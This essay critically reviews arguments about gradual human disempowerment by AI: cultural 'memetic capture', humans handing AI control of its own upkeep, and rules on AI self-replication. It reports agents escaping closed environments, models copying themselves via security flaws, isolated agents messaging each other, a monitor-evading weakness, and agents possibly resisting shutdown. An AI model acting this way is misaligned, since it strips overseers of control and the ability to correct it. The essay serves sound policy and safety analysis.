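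Jedlička's main objection is that the argument includes only feedback that makes things worse. In it, society slides towards disaster with little opposition, whereas in the past disruptive technology provoked resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers attacked threshing machines. Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that farmers were slow to bring the threshing machines back, although historians often describe such revolts as failures. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on studios' use of AI.

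The strike worked because the studios still needed writers, and Kulveit and colleagues would agree. They argue that strikes lose their force when AI can do the work, and that protests lose much of theirs when a government can rely on automated police. Jedlička's objection is therefore strong for the near future but weaker for a later stage, when people have already lost their bargaining power. This is a reason to make protective rules early. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives, but such resistance can stop one development without giving anyone control over what replaces it.

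Another weak premise is that keeping people in charge always puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose it costs $10 to have a person check a decision, and an unchecked decision goes badly wrong once in 1,000 times. If the company has to pay $5,000 for each disaster, its expected loss per unchecked decision is $5, so it saves money by not checking. If the law makes it pay for the full harm, say $20,000, the expected loss is $20, and checking is cheaper, assuming the check catches the error. Courts and legislatures can therefore change which companies have the advantage. But this works only while courts and legislatures remain responsive to people and the checkers can understand what they check.

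### Culture without human carriers

The argument about culture departs the most from earlier worries about automation. Ideas have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. The Shakers, an American religious movement that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century but have only a handful today, because they depended on converts and did not find enough. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence on people roughly limited how harmful a culture could be, because a culture that ruined its communities tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could create ideas, spread them and act on them, an ideology could thrive without benefiting any human community. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is otherwise partly critical, calls this a great point.

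The old limit was loose, however. It did not prevent slavery or wars of religion, because a society can prosper while its practices are terrible for many people. Removing the limit would be dangerous mainly if the people who remained could no longer choose which ideas AI systems spread.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how people might lose this choice. In memetic capture, AI gradually takes over making, selecting, passing on and questioning culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't tell that this has happened. AI can do this by producing songs and stories more cheaply than people can, by choosing what people see, and by replacing the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they value.

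Sahoo thinks that culture is the most dangerous route to disempowerment because people may not notice the loss. They know when they lose their jobs, but if a culture changes what they want, they may be content with the result and see nothing to resist. This argument has some merit, but it makes the claim hard to test. People who grew up with books seldom miss the ability to memorise long poems, and most of us would not say that print had disempowered them. A lack of complaints is therefore compatible with either disempowerment or ordinary cultural change. A better test would be whether people still approved of their new tastes after learning how they had acquired them.

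The evidence so far is thin. Kulveit and colleagues and Sahoo both cite "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes threatening character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Newspapers and social media spread its conversations, which became available as training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sahoo attributes the spread to the training process rather than to people. But users had prompted Bing to behave as Sydney, and journalists had made the character famous. A model trained on text about Sydney can imitate it, just as it can imitate Dracula. Developers also noticed the character and trained or instructed their models to avoid it.

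Sahoo's nearest precedent is the algorithms that choose posts on social media, which he says have made politics more extreme and changed election results. But in an experiment around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues showed consenting Facebook and Instagram users their posts in chronological order instead of the order an algorithm would have chosen, and after three months the users' political attitudes had hardly changed. The experiment could not show what years of algorithmic feeds did to a whole society, but it counts against treating these effects as established.

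To detect capture early, Sahoo proposes an index with four parts. One of them is

(time spent with other people) / (time spent with other people + time spent with AI).

Someone who spends three hours a day with people and one with a chatbot scores 0.75. But if a widower who sees people for an hour a day adds an hour with a chatbot, his score drops from 1 to 0.5, although he sees people as much as before. Any use of AI lowers the index, whether or not it replaces time with people.

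Permanent citizens' assemblies would set the limits, and new kinds of cultural AI would need approval before release, so that people could judge them before the AI influenced their judgement. Sahoo admits that a community might freely choose more AI in its culture, and that there is no clear way to resolve this. This is a serious problem for his proposal, which must distinguish a free choice from a symptom of capture.

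### Control that people hand over

Preston Estep's *Instrumental succession* describes a different route, in which people already do for AI systems what theorists of instrumental convergence expected the systems to do for themselves. AI companies guard their models against theft and interference, improve them, and buy them computing power and electricity. A model therefore gets much of what a power-seeking machine would seek, without having any goals of its own. Estep predicts that people will gradually delegate these activities to the AI, until it decides how to protect and improve itself. He compares this to a car with two sets of controls, in which the human does all the driving at first but eventually has a steering wheel that no longer works.

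AI researchers already delegate work in this way, and models write much of their code. So far, Estep's thesis describes this delegation better than it supports the claim that the AI would come to act for its own sake. Farmers fence wheat, fertilise it and clear land for it, and wheat has never taken over any of these jobs. An AI model might take over its keepers' jobs because it can learn from records of what they do. For instance, an agent that has learned to keep a company's servers running might resist an unexpected shutdown, as a good engineer would. Researchers could test this by training agents on such work and then trying to switch them off.

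Estep proposes that humans merge with AI and that the major AI systems merge with one another, so that they stop competing. He thinks the merger with humans has already begun, because language models consist of human thought in another form. This again infers human control from human origin, but a model can contain human ideas without giving the people who had them any power over it. Estep also advises against unnecessary barriers to communication between AI systems, though the attack on Hugging Face suggests that some barriers are necessary. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A single merged system would end the competition that drives companies to take risks, but if it went wrong, no independent system could help correct it.

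### Rules about copying

The comparison with evolution suggests a more specific approach, controlling how AI systems multiply. Müller and colleagues want the "reproduction" of AI to stay under centralised human control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they say this control must be "absolute and complete".

It cannot be absolute any longer, because people have already downloaded a great many models and can copy them at home. But it may not need to be. Suppose that each escaped copy of an AI system makes R further copies, on average, before somebody deletes it. Counting the first one, a single escape then leads to

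1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

copies in all, as long as R is less than 1. If R is 0.5, this comes to 2 copies, and if R is 0.9, it comes to 10. If R is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. What matters is therefore to find and delete copies faster than they spread, as health officials try to do with infections.

For large models this looks feasible, since few computers can run them. Data-centre owners in nearly every country with enough suitable hardware would have to know their customers and recognise and report forbidden models. This will become harder as smaller models get more capable and ordinary computers get faster. A central authority that could decide which AI systems may exist would also have great power over everyone who depends on them, so the burden would shift to the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

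A narrower proposal, of a kind Boudry also favours, is to ban the release of AI agents that replicate themselves. It is hard to define which agents the ban should cover. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models broke into other computers through security flaws and copied themselves there. Banning every agent capable of this could outlaw the best programming assistants, but a ban limited to agents designed to spread would miss those that spread by accident.

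The law could instead restrict what an agent is allowed to do, for example by forbidding anyone to release an agent that can rent computers and install itself on them without a person's approval. Such a rule would discourage careless releases and give data centres clear grounds for deleting any such agents they find, which would lower R. It would not stop criminals. People kept writing computer viruses after Morris became the first person convicted by a jury under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

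Rana and Singh want regulators to assess how capable of evolution an AI system is, as well as how capable it is in general. They would examine five properties:

1. whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
2. whether changes last, for example in its memories, tools, code or added weights
3. whether it has ways to vary, such as rewriting its instructions or merging models
4. whether something favours some variants over others, such as a benchmark, sales or success at avoiding detection
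5. what it can reach, including web browsers, cloud services and robots

Many ordinary agents have most of these properties to some degree. A coding assistant may keep notes, write new tools and have internet access, and its developer keeps whichever version customers like best. Adding up the five scores would therefore be misleading, because evolution needs copying, lasting changes and selection together. A system that scores high on everything except copying is not an evolving population, but it might quickly become one if somebody gave it a cloud account and permission to spend money. Regulators would need to know which of the three requirements a system lacks and how easily someone could supply it.

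Rana and Singh give no numbers for these properties, but they propose specific limits on release. Agents should not acquire cloud resources or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant should carry a digital signature that can be revoked. Developers should keep records of descent, covering changes to weights, instructions, memories and tools, so that they can find the relatives of a model that turns out to be dangerous. Such records would help in cases like subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait that nobody can see in its training data, but they would have to show which models wrote the data as well as where the weights came from.

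These measures also need protection from the systems they govern. Signatures work only on computers that check them, and someone with a downloaded model can run it on one that doesn't. Rana and Singh want agents to run in closed environments and an independent party to log their riskier actions. But in OpenAI's tests agents escaped from such environments, and the weakness that METR and Redwood found could have hidden actions from the monitors. The logs would have to be kept on machines that the agents cannot reach, and outside inspectors would have to check the repairs.

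Finally, Rana and Singh would require tests of whether a system accepts being shut down in unfamiliar conditions. A model could pass every test and still be impossible to switch off in practice because a hospital or a power grid relied on it. Winner suggested in 1977 that people should sometimes disconnect a technology on purpose to find out what depends on it. Hospitals already practise working without their computers. Doing the same with an AI system every year would show how long its users could manage without it and whether that time was getting shorter.
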